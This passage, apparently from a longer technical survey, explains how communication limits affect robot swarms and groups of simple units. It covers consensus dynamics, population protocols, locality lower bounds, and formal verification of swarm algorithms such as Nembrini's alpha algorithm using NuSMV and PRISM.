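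More links reduce the response to fast signals because they dilute the leader's influence. An agent with $k$ neighbours gives the leader a weight of $1/k$. If every agent is linked to every other, the followers all move alike and exert no net pull on one another, so only the leader's small pull remains. A group with 2,048 followers then reacts 2,048 times more slowly than a single agent that responds only to the leader. If each agent has two neighbours, those beside the leader give it half their weight and can follow quickly, although those farther away lag behind.

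Mateo and colleagues checked this with 11 wheeled robots. One robot, the leader, kept turning at a constant rate while the others matched their neighbours' headings. When each robot had two neighbours, the four or five closest to the leader followed it reasonably well, whether it took 25 or 17 seconds per turn. When each robot was linked to all the others, the whole swarm followed closely at 25 seconds per turn, but its response collapsed at 17. The swarm was too small to show a best number of neighbours between two and ten.

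In every network Mateo and colleagues tried, any change that improved the response to slow signals worsened the response to fast ones. A designer who fixes the number of neighbours therefore also chooses which kind of disturbance the group will handle well. They suggest letting the number change during operation, but engineers would then have to verify that behaviour too.

### When more communication is better

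A group gains much less from being able to change its decision when the right answer stays the same. In *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022), robots estimate what fraction of a floor's tiles are black. How often they communicated affected how quickly they reached an accurate decision, but did not prevent them from agreeing. Denser swarms did better. Robots whose sensors were right only 62.5% of the time still got reasonable results, though slowly. When robots had few chances to communicate, they did better by prioritizing collecting information over exchanging it.

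Long range also suits urgent alarms, provided that units pass them on unchanged instead of voting or averaging. If every unit repeats an alarm as soon as it hears one, the alarm takes 50 rounds to reach everyone in a ring of 100 where each unit hears only its two nearest neighbours, but one round if everyone hears everyone. Talamali and colleagues also found that information spreads fastest in a fully connected swarm when no voting is involved. This is consistent with the result for fast disturbances, because Mateo's agents average what they receive, which weakens the signal. Even when sparsely linked, Mateo's robots would have been a poor alarm system, since about half of them lagged behind.

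Restriction also fails if it splits the group. In the averaging model, a group split into two unlinked parts has a second-largest eigenvalue of 1, so the disagreement between the parts never fades. Mateo and colleagues searched for the best networks of 11 agents and found that, for the fastest signals, these were separate clusters of two to four agents. Such a network scores well because the leader's few companions follow the leader closely, even though the other clusters never receive the signal.

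Talamali's swarm avoids this problem because its robots keep moving and carry opinions from one small group to the next. Each robot has 1.5 neighbours on average, well below the about 4.5 needed for most of the swarm to form a single connected network at any one moment. The same communication range might therefore fail if the robots stood still. Talamali and colleagues also found that robots with noise-free sensors performed well without exchanging any messages.

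The effect of a limit also depends on which information it excludes. *Flocking in complex environments* (2019) models agents that can attend to only a limited amount of information from their neighbours and surroundings combined. Strongly limited attention improved large-scale coordination, because the agents mostly attended to their neighbours' movements and largely ignored everything else, including signs of danger. Below a critical capacity, groups picked up new information less well than agents that did not interact at all. Talamali's shorter range, by contrast, reduced what robots heard from one another but left their own view of the sites unchanged. A limit on both sources together can therefore have the opposite effect from a limit on messages alone.

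### Errors, corrections and starting positions

A short range slows the spread of errors. Suppose one of 100 averaging units starts with a reading that is too high by 100, and the rest are correct. If every unit is linked to every other, they are all too high by 1 after one round. In the ring, the error has reached only 21 units after ten rounds, which leaves time to find the fault before it affects the rest. But the error is more concentrated, with the faulty unit still too high by about 18. If nobody intervenes, every unit in the ring also ends up too high by 1.

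A unit whose value stays wrong does more damage. It acts like a leader that never moves, and in Mateo's model all the followers eventually match such a leader in any connected network. Fewer links can delay this but cannot prevent it. Corrections travel over the same links as errors, so they are delayed too. (How errors spread among LLM agents, which do not simply average, is a separate question.)

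In a sparsely linked group, the result at a given time also depends more on where the units started. After 23 rounds in the ring of 100, a unit's value reflects only its own starting value and those of the 23 units on either side. Rearranging the same starting values around the ring would generally change the unit's value at that point, whereas it would make no difference in the fully linked group. An engineer forecasting a sparse group's short-term behavior therefore needs to know which units started near each other and, if the units move, which are likely to meet.

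In voting swarms, the robots' initial opinions can matter more than their positions. In Talamali's model, a swarm that communicates over short distances ends up at the better site regardless of which site it supported before, although chance meetings affect how long this takes. A swarm that communicates over long distances can settle on either site, and its initial opinion largely determines which. In simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots that started at the worse site never moved to the better one. These swarms were predictable, but they failed the liveness requirement that a swarm eventually choose the best site.

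## What groups of simple units can compute

Computer scientists have proved theorems like Steinberg and Solovey's about much larger classes of units. These theorems establish which questions a group can answer, how many rounds of communication it needs, and how hard its rule is for an engineer to check.

### Units that meet in pairs

In 2004, Dana Angluin and colleagues proposed a model of very limited units called a population protocol. One motivating example was a flock of birds carrying small sensors, which cannot control which other sensors they meet. In the form that Aspnes and Ruppert (2007) describe in *An Introduction to Population Protocols*, a protocol consists of:

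- a finite set of states, which does not grow with the group
- a starting state for each input a unit can receive, such as a sensor reading
- a table that gives, for any two states, the new states of two units that meet
- an output, such as yes or no, for each state.

In the version used here, every pair of units is equally likely to meet at each step. The units have too little memory to store an identifier, so only the number of units in each state matters. The group has answered a question once every unit shows the correct output and no later meeting can change any unit's output.

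Majority voting is the running example in *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols* by Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017). Each unit starts as A or B, and the group has to decide which is more common, with ties going to B. A capital letter stands for a live vote. A small letter stands for a unit that has lost its vote but still reports an opinion. There are four rules:

1. When A meets B, they become a and b.
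2. When A meets b, the b becomes a.
3. When B meets a, the a becomes b.
4. When a meets b, the a becomes b.

Here is one possible run with three As and two Bs:

| Meeting | Units that meet | Rule | States of units 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A A A B B |
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 | a A A b B |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 3 | b A A b B |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 1 | b A a b b |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 | a A a b b |
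| 5 | 3 and 4 | 4 | a A b b b |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 2 | a A a b b |
| 7 | 2 and 4 | 2 | a A a a b |
| 8 | 2 and 5 | 2 | a A a a a |

After the eighth meeting, no rule can change anything, and all five units report A. The protocol works for groups of any size. Live votes disappear only in pairs, one A and one B, so any that survive belong to the majority. A surviving A will eventually meet all the remaining bs in a row. In a tie, no live votes survive, but the last cancellation leaves a b, which the fourth rule spreads.

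That guarantee can be almost useless in practice. A single A needs an average of 85 meetings to convert four bs, and about 6.9 million to convert ten. When only one of the ten bs is left, it is nine times as likely to meet an a and turn it back into a b as it is to meet the A. Without the fourth rule, the averages drop to 21 and 161 meetings, but a tie could then leave the group divided forever.

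The guarantee also assumes that no unit fails. Suppose up to five units may crash. If there are five more As than Bs, five As may crash before they meet anyone, and the remaining units cannot distinguish this from a tie. Aspnes and Ruppert explain that the group can still decide correctly if the margin is always greater than five.

### Semilinear predicates

A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the starting counts, such as whether A has a majority. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, proved that population protocols can compute exactly the semilinear predicates. These are the ones that can be put together, using "and", "or" and "not", from finitely many conditions of the forms

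$$a_1x_1 + \dots + a_kx_k < b \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1x_1 + \dots + a_kx_k \equiv c \pmod m$$

where $x_i$ is the number of units that start with input $i$ and the other letters are fixed whole numbers. If $x$ units start as A and $y$ as B, A has a majority when $y - x < 0$, and more than 40% of the units are As when $2y - 3x < 0$. A group can also determine whether it has an even number of members.

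A group that can compute only semilinear predicates cannot determine whether the number of Cs, $z$, is the product of the other two counts, $x$ and $y$. The counts for which a semilinear predicate is true form a finite number of sets, each consisting of a starting point plus any number of copies of certain fixed steps. If $z = xy$ were semilinear, it would still be semilinear with the extra condition $x = y$, which leaves the points $(x, x, x^2)$. There are infinitely many of these points, so at least one set would contain an endless row of them along which $x$ and $z$ each grow by a fixed amount. This is impossible because $z = x^2$, which grows by a larger amount each time $x$ increases by the same step.

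Giving each unit a thousand states instead of four does not let the group compute more predicates, because a thousand is still a fixed number. However, the theorem covers only final answers. Angluin and colleagues point out that the set of arrangements a group can pass through need not be semilinear, so the theorem does little to help an engineer with safety properties.

The units generally cannot detect when they have finished, because some unit may not have met any others yet, and its input could still change the answer.

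### How far information travels

Any two units in a population protocol can meet, but in a fixed interaction graph units communicate only with their neighbours, so distance also limits what they can compute. Suppose the units act in rounds, and in each round every unit sends its neighbours messages of any length. In the first round, a unit can learn only what its neighbours knew at the start. In the second, it can learn what its neighbours learned in the first, so information can reach it from up to two links away. After $r$ rounds, its state can depend only on units within $r$ links, however much it can remember or compute.

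Some tasks need at least $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two units farthest apart. Suppose that every unit has to report whether any unit has detected a fire. After $D - 1$ rounds, one of the two farthest units has received the same messages whether or not the other has detected a fire. It therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

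Other tasks need much less information from far away. Suppose an even number of units, each with a unique identifier, form a ring and must choose radio time slots so that no two neighbours transmit at once. Computer scientists call this colouring the ring.

With only two slots, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the size of the ring. If it did not, a large enough ring would contain two units whose views do not overlap. Moving a unit that neither can see from one arc between them to the other would leave their views, and therefore their slots, unchanged. But it would also change the distance between them from even to odd or vice versa, so the slots would have to clash somewhere in one of the two arrangements.

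A third slot makes the task far easier, though not free. Linial (1992), in *Locality in Distributed Graph Algorithms*, proved that the number of rounds must still grow with the number of units, $n$. Laurinharju and Suomela (2014), in *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy*, state the bound for $T$ rounds as

$$T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log^* n - 1$$

where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm before the result is 1 or less. For 65,536 it is only 4. Their proof turns any rule into one that sees less but uses more slots:

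1. After one round, a unit knows three identifiers in a row: its own and its neighbours'. The rule picks one of three slots for each such triple.
2. Now hide the third identifier, and let the unit output the set of slots that the rule might have picked. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets. Neighbours still get different outputs (at least where identifiers increase along the ring), since otherwise the original rule could have given two neighbours the same slot.
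3. Hide another identifier in the same way. The unit now knows one identifier and has $2^8 = 256$ possible outputs.
4. A rule that sees one identifier must give every identifier a different output, because any two could be neighbours. One round is therefore too few for a ring of more than 256 units.

The same steps rule out two rounds only when there are more than $2^{2^{256}}$ units, far more than anyone could build. An earlier method by Cole and Vishkin matches the bound up to a constant factor. According to *Local Conflict Coloring Revisited* (2020), Naor proved in 1991 that letting units choose at random does not remove the bound.

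### Choosing a leader

Many group rules begin by choosing one unit to coordinate the others. Identical units on a ring cannot do this if they are deterministic and act in step. Angluin proved this in 1980, and Aspnes outlines the proof in his lecture notes chapter *Leader election*. All the units start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and make the same change, so they end the round in the same state. If one unit declares itself the leader, all of them do. Daymude's deadlocked robots stay stuck for a similar reason.

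In a population protocol, the meetings themselves create differences. Every unit can start as a leader, and whenever two leaders meet, one steps down. With random meetings this takes $(n-1)^2$ meetings on average, or 9,801 for 100 units. However, if the last leader crashes, this rule cannot create another. (Researchers have since used leader election and colouring to test groups of LLM agents.)

### Small messages

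The CONGEST model adds a message-size limit of roughly $\log n$ bits per link per round, enough for about one identifier. The limit doesn't slow units that are passing on a fire alarm, which takes one bit, but it slows them a lot when a large amount of information has to pass through a few links.

Suppose 1,000 sensors are linked to one gateway, which is linked to a second, and a unit attached to the second gateway has to collect a one-bit reading from every sensor. If messages can be any size, this takes three rounds. If each link carries only 10 bits per round, the readings need 100 rounds just to cross the link between the gateways.

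A limit on message size can make a task impractical even when every unit is only a few links from all the others. Measuring the network's diameter $D$ is one such task. If messages can be any size, units can share everything they know, and each has a map of the whole network after about $D$ rounds. Le Gall and Magniez (2018) note in *Sublinear-Time Quantum Computation of the Diameter in CONGEST Networks* that in the CONGEST model, which limits message size, the number of rounds needed is nearly proportional to the number of units $n$, even when the diameter stays constant as the network grows. Abboud and colleagues (2016) proved in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Distributed Distance Computations, Even in Sparse Networks* that this remains true when the network has few links and the units can make random choices.

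### What extra abilities add

Some of these limits disappear when units gain one more ability:

- Identifiers let units on a ring elect a leader, for instance the one with the largest identifier. If the units of a population protocol can also remember a few of the identifiers they meet, the group can test for products.
- Random choices also make leader election possible on a ring of known size, since units can draw numbers until one has the highest. They do not shorten distances.
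- A leader makes a population protocol faster. Angluin and colleagues report that the expected number of meetings for a semilinear predicate falls from the order of $n^2 \log n$ to $n \log^4 n$. With random meetings, a leader can also direct more general calculations, including multiplication, with a small chance of error.
- Memory that grows with the group extends what it can compute with certainty. Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and Stachowiak (2026), in *Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols*, let the number of states grow as a power of $\log n$. Their groups can multiply two counts quickly, provided that the result fits the output range, and the answer is eventually correct with probability 1. The construction assumes that any two units can meet and that the designer knows the approximate size of the group.

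What a group can compute at all depends more on its units' memory than on the size of their messages. Amir, Aspnes and colleagues (2020) proved in *Message complexity of population protocols* that units with unlimited memory can compute any computable function using one-bit messages.

Restricting the interaction graph can also let a group compute more. Aspnes and Ruppert describe units in a line, each able to interact only with the units beside it. The line can act as the memory of a general-purpose computer, with each unit storing one symbol, because a unit's fixed position distinguishes it from the others. Such a group can compute many predicates that are not semilinear. A designer who removes links to keep a group simple may therefore enable it to run complicated programs.

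### The difficulty of checking a protocol

A population protocol is well specified if, from any given start, the group is certain to settle on the same answer every time. Esparza (2021) warns in *Population Protocols* that the first design for a protocol is hardly ever correct, so engineers need a way to check their designs. A computer can check a single group size by brute force. For example, a hundred units with four possible states each have only 176,851 possible configurations, but a guarantee for every group size has to cover infinitely many configurations.

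Esparza, Ganty, Leroux and Majumdar proved in 2015 that an algorithm can always decide whether a protocol is well specified. (For more general kinds of units, no algorithm can decide this in every case.) They also proved that the problem is at least as hard as reachability in Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove some tokens and add others. Places correspond to a protocol's states and tokens to its units, but a Petri net can also create and destroy tokens. The reachability problem asks whether one arrangement of tokens can lead to another.

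Researchers have known for over 40 years that it is decidable whether a vector addition system can reach a given configuration, but they settled the problem's difficulty only recently. Leroux and Schmitz (2019), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension*, gave an upper limit on the computation needed, based on the Ackermann function. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, showed that the worst cases are that hard. The Ackermann function outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height, and its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.

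These are worst cases, and many protocols are much easier to verify. Blondin and colleagues looked for protocols whose rules fall into layers, where each layer eventually stops changing anything and later layers cannot restart earlier ones. The majority protocol has this structure, and so does at least one protocol for every semilinear predicate. In less than a second, their software proved that protocols with up to 20 states were well specified for every group size. It needed less than an hour for one with 70 states and 2,500 transitions. But many protocols designed to be fast or to use few states lack this structure, and Esparza mentions a fast majority protocol with tens of thousands of states. A later version of the software, released in 2020, uses a more general proof method.

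Weakening the units does not necessarily make checking easier. Esparza, Jaax and colleagues (2019), in *The Complexity of Verifying Population Protocols*, compared several forms of communication, whose power Angluin and colleagues had already worked out:

| What happens when two units interact | What the group can decide | Difficulty of checking for every group size |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's state, and both can change | All semilinear predicates | At least that of Petri net reachability |
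| One sends a message, and both can change, but the sender learns nothing about the receiver | Counts up to a fixed limit, and remainders | At least that of Petri net reachability |
| One observes the other's current state, and only the observer changes | Counts up to a fixed limit | PSPACE-complete |
| One observes the other's state after a possible delay, and only the observer changes | Whether each input is present | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |

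PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and $\Pi_2^p$ is a class within it. Problems in both classes can require a lot of computation, but the amount grows far more slowly with input size than the Ackermann function.

If the sender cannot see the receiver's state, the group can no longer compute a majority vote, yet checking a protocol can still be as hard as Petri net reachability. Checking becomes much easier only when the observed unit cannot change state when it is observed. Then, if one unit can change state by observing another, every other unit in the first unit's state can make the same change, so the checker no longer has to track which of them did. Checking such a protocol for every group size is about as hard as checking it for a single starting configuration.

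## Model checking a swarm of fixed size

If a model contains a fixed number of robots, each with finitely many states, a computer can search everything the group could do. The search either proves that the model always behaves as required or finds an example of how it fails. But the number of states grows so fast with the number of robots that engineers can only do this for a few robots, or for models that leave out most of what the robots do.

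### The procedure

Model checking has five steps:

1. The engineer writes each robot as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states and of the permitted changes between them. Positions must also come from a finite list, so a grid usually replaces the floor.
2. The checker combines the machines. A state of the group consists of one state for each robot. The engineer has to decide whether the robots move together or in turn.
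3. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic.
4. The checker explores every state that the group can reach from any permitted start.
5. If some run breaks the requirement, the checker prints that run as a counterexample. Otherwise the requirement holds in every run of the model.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. The two main ones are $G$ ("always") and $F$ ("eventually"). The safety property that robots never collide is $G\,\neg\textit{collision}$, where $\neg$ means "not", and the liveness property that they eventually gather is $F\,\textit{gathered}$. The operators can be combined, and their order matters. $GF\,p$ means that whenever $p$ is false, it later becomes true, while $FG\,p$ means that from some moment on $p$ stays true. A robot that loses radio contact every minute and always regains it satisfies $GF\,\textit{connected}$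 but not $FG\,\textit{connected}$.

The checker can disprove a safety property by finding a path to a bad state. A liveness property fails only in an infinite run, but in a finite model, a group that runs forever must eventually return to an earlier state. The checker therefore looks for a path into a loop in which the required event never happens.

### The alpha algorithm

Nembrini's alpha algorithm keeps a swarm together by radio. The robots have no data on their own or each other's positions. Each one drives forward, regularly broadcasts a message and counts the robots in range. If the count falls below a threshold, $\alpha$, the robot turns through 180° on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction, because otherwise the swarm would collapse. A higher $\alpha$ gives a smaller, more tightly connected swarm.

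Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, wrote a simplified version in temporal logic. Their robots move on a grid with four headings and do not avoid collisions. With $\alpha = 1$, a robot reacts only when it has no neighbour at all:

| Mode | Any neighbour in range? | Action | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Move ahead | Forward |
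| Forward | No | Turn 180° and move | Coherence |
| Coherence | No | Move ahead | Coherence |
| Coherence | Yes | Turn 90° left or right at random and move | Forward |

The specification of the swarm joins the specifications of all the robots with "and", and adds that only one robot acts at a time. (The formula for this last condition is a chain of exclusive ors which, read literally, is also true when three robots act at once. A specification can contain mistakes too.)

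Winfield and colleagues then wrote down two emergent properties that a designer might want:

- $GF$(every robot has a neighbour in range)
- $FG$(every robot has at least $k$ neighbours in range)

Neither requires the swarm to stay together. With $k = 3$, eight robots could split into two groups of four, drift apart forever and still satisfy both. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged this gap and noted that the alpha algorithm can split a swarm this way.

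### Two robots pass and three fail

*Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and Fisher, 2011) applied model checking to the algorithm. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis using NuSMV, an open-source model checker. In its model, the robots move on a grid that wraps around, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot moves one square per step, sidesteps if the square ahead is occupied, and has a radio range that covers the eight squares around it. At the start, the robots occupy different squares, are in contact with the swarm, and can have any heading.

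The requirement was $GF\,\textit{con}_i$ for every robot $i$, where $\textit{con}_i$ means that robot $i$ has at least $\alpha$ neighbours. No robot may stay out of contact forever, but the robots need not all be in contact at the same moment. With $\alpha = 1$, this rules out a permanent split of two or three robots, since one part would be a single robot with no neighbours, but four robots could separate permanently into two pairs and still satisfy the requirement.

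Dixon and colleagues tried four assumptions about timing:

- **Synchrony:** all robots move at the same moment.
- **Strict turn taking:** robots move one at a time in a fixed order.
- **Non-strict turn taking:** each robot moves once per round, but the order can change, so a robot may move last in one round and first in the next.
- **Fair asynchrony:** a robot may take any number of steps before another moves, as long as every robot keeps getting turns.

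The requirement held for two robots under synchrony, on every grid tried from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. It failed for two robots under the other three assumptions, and for three robots under all four.

One failure under strict turn taking shows why timing matters. Two robots are heading north in neighbouring columns, and the second robot is one row ahead of the first. The second moves first and ends up two rows ahead. On its turn, the first robot finds nobody in range, turns round and moves south. The second robot then finds nobody in range either and does the same. Both now travel south forever, out of range of each other. If they had moved at the same time, they would never have lost contact.

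Dixon and colleagues had expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic assumption, because real robots have no common clock. After seeing the counterexamples, they preferred synchrony. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per movement step, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same time. This argument is reasonable, but the only positive result depends on an assumption they chose after seeing the results. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) rejected synchrony for this algorithm in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, because it lets two robots swap squares in a single step, which physical robots cannot do.

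With three robots, the algorithm fails even under synchrony. In this counterexample on a 5 × 5 grid, the numbers are column and row, both counted from 0:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), north | (0, 1), north | (1, 0), south |
| 1 | (0, 1), north | (0, 2), north | (1, 4), south, out of range |
| 2 | (0, 2), north | (0, 3), north | (1, 0), north, out of range |
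| 3 | (0, 3), north | (0, 4), north | (1, 1), north, out of range |
| 7 | Same as step 2 | Same as step 2 | Same as step 2 |

Robot 3 immediately detects that it has lost the others and turns to follow them, but it is two rows behind and no faster than they are. Robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other, so neither reacts. Step 7 repeats step 2, and the sequence then loops. None of the robots makes a random turn, so the failure does not depend on chance.

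Doubling the radio range did not help, and neither did raising $\alpha$ to 2. In one run with $\alpha = 2$, all three robots end up travelling north in single-minded search of a second neighbour. Dixon and colleagues attributed the failures to a weakness that Nembrini had already described and had overcome in a later version, the beta algorithm: a swarm can lose a robot or group that hangs on by a single link. (Robot 3 above starts within range of both the others, so even two links may not be enough.)

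The fault found by the checker was therefore already known, but the checker also produced a set of exact starting positions. Dixon and colleagues used these in a separate simulation and saw the same kinds of failure. Earlier simulations had typically used 40 robots and thresholds of 5, 10 or 15. Such runs are closer to real use than three robots on a small grid, but each run covers only one possible sequence of events.

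Small grids are less of a limitation than small swarms, because Dixon and colleagues proved that if a failure under synchrony does not depend on the grid wrapping around, it also occurs on every larger grid. The proof applies only to failures, so the success of two robots is established only for the grids the team tested.

### State-space explosion

On an 8 × 8 grid, a robot can be in any of 64 squares, with four headings and two modes, which makes $64 \times 4 \times 2 = 512$ states. Each extra robot multiplies the number of group states by 512:

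| Robots | States of the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 262,144 |
| 3 | about $1.3 \times 10^8$ |
| 10 | about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ |

The number of states grows rapidly as robots are added, which researchers call state-space explosion. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 39 billion years to examine them all for ten robots. Timing can add more states, because the model has to record whose turn it is. For three robots, non-strict turn taking multiplies the number of states by 21, to about 2.8 billion.

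NuSMV represents whole sets of states as compact logical structures, called binary decision diagrams, and works on these sets instead of visiting states one at a time. Even so, some of the three-robot checks took several hours, while the two-robot checks took at most two minutes.

Antuña and colleagues used symmetry to shrink the model. They fixed one robot at square (0, 0), facing north, and recorded the others relative to it. When the fixed robot would move north, the model moves all the others south, and when it would turn, the model rotates the others around it. This works because the grid has no landmarks, so shifting or turning the whole swarm does not affect how the robots behave. A model that records absolute positions would treat every shifted or turned copy of the swarm as a separate state.

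On an $m \times m$ grid, this removes a factor of $4m^2$ from the number of states, one for each combination of square and heading that the fixed robot could have had. For the 8 × 8 grid the factor is 256. The actual saving was about half that, because the new model needed an extra variable for random turns. For three robots under fair asynchrony, the number of states fell from 134 million to 1.1 million. Antuña and colleagues could then check three robots on grids up to 16 × 16, where the previous limit was 8 × 8. The time for one check on a 6 × 6 grid fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes, and the verdicts stayed the same.

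The method saves this factor only once, however, and adding a fourth robot on the 8 × 8 grid multiplies the number of states by 512, which more than cancels the saving. A full check of four robots on a 6 × 6 grid did not finish within the five-day limit. Antuña and colleagues found a counterexample for four robots by restricting the robots' starting positions. This shows that the requirement fails, but finding no counterexample under that restriction would not have shown that it holds. Proving a property for every group size at once requires different methods, such as the one in Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2019).

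Antuña and colleagues also built their own model of the alpha algorithm, treating collision avoidance more explicitly, and got different results. Under strict turn taking, two robots on a 5 × 5 grid passed in the new model but had failed in Dixon's. Antuña and colleagues thought their version was closer to the intended algorithm, but left open whether either model was wrong. Both checks were exhaustive, so the difference must come from how each team translated the same short rule into a grid model.

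### Checking probabilities

A standard checker can show that a bad run is possible, but not how likely it is. This is a serious drawback when robots make random choices. Antuña and colleagues attributed some of their failures to runs in which robots repeat the same unhelpful random moves forever. If each move is an independent random choice, such a run has probability zero.

In probabilistic model checking, the engineer assigns a probability to each change of state and calculates how likely a property is to hold. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, give the two usual forms. $P_{\geq 0.5}(F\,p)$ is true if $p$ eventually holds with a probability of at least 0.5, and false otherwise. $P_{=?}(F\,p)$ gives the probability itself, so this kind of checking can produce forecasts as well as guarantees.

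Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2010), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used a probabilistic checker called PRISM to study robots that forage for food. A robot is in one of five modes:

- **Searching** for food. If it finds some, it starts grabbing, and if it runs out of time, it goes home.
- **Grabbing** the food. It succeeds with probability 0.8 per step, and loses sight of the food with probability 0.1, in which case it searches again.
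- **Depositing** the food at the nest.
- **Homing**, or returning without food.
- **Resting** before the next search.

Searching and grabbing use 50 units of energy per step, while homing uses 4 and resting uses 2. Each food item gives the swarm 250 units.

PRISM can handle about $10^{10}$ states, which is far too few to model 100 robots individually. Even without the timers, five modes each would give $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, combinations. But the robots are identical, so Konur and colleagues recorded only how many were in each mode, which leaves about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 robots among five modes. At each step, the model's equations move the average number of robots, rounded to a whole number, from one mode to the next. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 30% chance of finding food, six start grabbing and 14 continue to search.

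Konur and colleagues obtained answers such as these:

- The probability that the swarm's energy never falls below its initial level after the first 2,000 seconds, in a run of 10,000 seconds, is 0.59.
- If food becomes steadily scarcer, the probability that the energy at some point exceeds 3 million units, from a start of 2 million, and is also above 3 million at the end is 0.31.
- If robots decide when to stop resting according to how many others have come back with food, the probability that at least 10 robots are always searching after 2,000 seconds is 0.99.

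These numbers cover a range of conditions, so they don't forecast how one particular swarm will do. The first, for example, covers swarms of 100 to 500 robots and chances of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Because the equations follow average numbers, the model largely leaves out chance differences between individual robots, and much of the uncertainty in the 0.59 seems to come from the range of settings. An engineer who knows how much food there is should repeat the check with that value. In simulations of 100 robots, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was lower.

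*Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012) is a fuller analysis. According to Dixon's 2015 slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, it covered more variants, including one that replaced all the time limits with probabilities, and its results were similar to those of the original simulations for the same settings.

Counting makes large swarms manageable by discarding the robots' positions. The foraging model can therefore be used to study energy or the number of searchers, but not collisions or radio contact. Gainer and colleagues kept some positions when they modelled small aircraft that spread out over a grid of points to find a user on the ground. To keep the model small, they launched exactly one aircraft per step and assumed that aircraft never collide. In the simulations on which they based the model, 2.6% of 7,500 aircraft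 had collided. That may be negligible for estimating how long a search takes, but the model cannot be used to show that the aircraft are safe. For models too large to search completely, Gainer and colleagues used statistical model checking, which is not exhaustive because it estimates a probability from a sample of runs.

### Comparing the model with the robots

All these results are about models. In most of the checks, for example, the alpha model gives the robots' steps, collision sensors and radios the same range of one square. Dixon notes that in the intended design, the step is shorter than the sensor range, which is shorter than the radio range. The model also leaves out unreliable radio contact at the edge of the range. Dixon describes verification as an aid to design that does not replace simulations or experiments.

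Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, propose a "corroborative approach" that checks the same requirements with several methods and compares the answers. Their example is a public cloakroom where a swarm of five robots searches an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers (small platforms that hold coats and bags) and takes them to a deposit area. The robots wander at random, so one may block the fire exit. One requirement is that no robot ever enters a red zone in front of the exit, and that no more than one at a time enters an amber zone around it.

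They tested this at four levels:

1. A formal model in PRISM.
2. A simple simulation, which they ran 1,000 times for 200 seconds.
3. A detailed simulation with realistic physics, which they ran 10 times. It used the same control code as the physical robots.
4. Five trials with physical robots, tracked by cameras.

All the levels agreed that the swarm breaks the requirement. In the formal model built from the simple simulation, the counterexample reaches the red zone at step 11 of 200, or after about 11 seconds. But the levels disagreed considerably on how bad the problem was. A robot was in the red zone in 14 of that model's 200 steps, compared with 46 of 200 in the model built from the detailed simulation. The physical robots spent longer still in the forbidden zones:

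| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences, because the robots move at random and small inaccuracies in a simulation add up. With only five physical trials, they could not tell how much of the gap was due to chance. The cameras also sometimes lost sight of robots, for instance when one was under a carrier, and recorded 79% to 90% of the positions.

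The agreement on the verdict is also weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. A swarm that breaks a rule for a large part of every run will fail almost any test, so this case does not show whether the levels would agree about a rule that robots break once in a thousand runs. The formal model also depends on the simulations, because Abeywickrama and colleagues filled it with averages from the simulated runs. This keeps the model close to the simulated behaviour, but PRISM then searches a summary of those runs and may miss behaviour that never occurred in them. Dixon's model was built directly from the rule, so it can include behaviour that simulations never produced, but it may match simulated behaviour less closely.

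The comparison exposed problems in the design. The formal analysis showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, which could leave them dodging one another indefinitely. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add random time limits to prevent this. The verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulation had no state for dropping off a carrier, so robots went straight from picking one up to searching for the next. The designers added the missing state.

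## Verifying a rule for any number of units

When robots running the alpha algorithm acted in synchrony, two never lost contact for good, but three could. Checking a rule at one group size is therefore poor evidence about the next size, and a swarm's size often changes while it works because robots break down or engineers add more. The aim of parameterised verification is to prove that a rule gives a required property in groups of every size.

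### No general method

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can correctly determine, for every local rule and every property, whether the property holds for all group sizes. In other words, the problem is undecidable.

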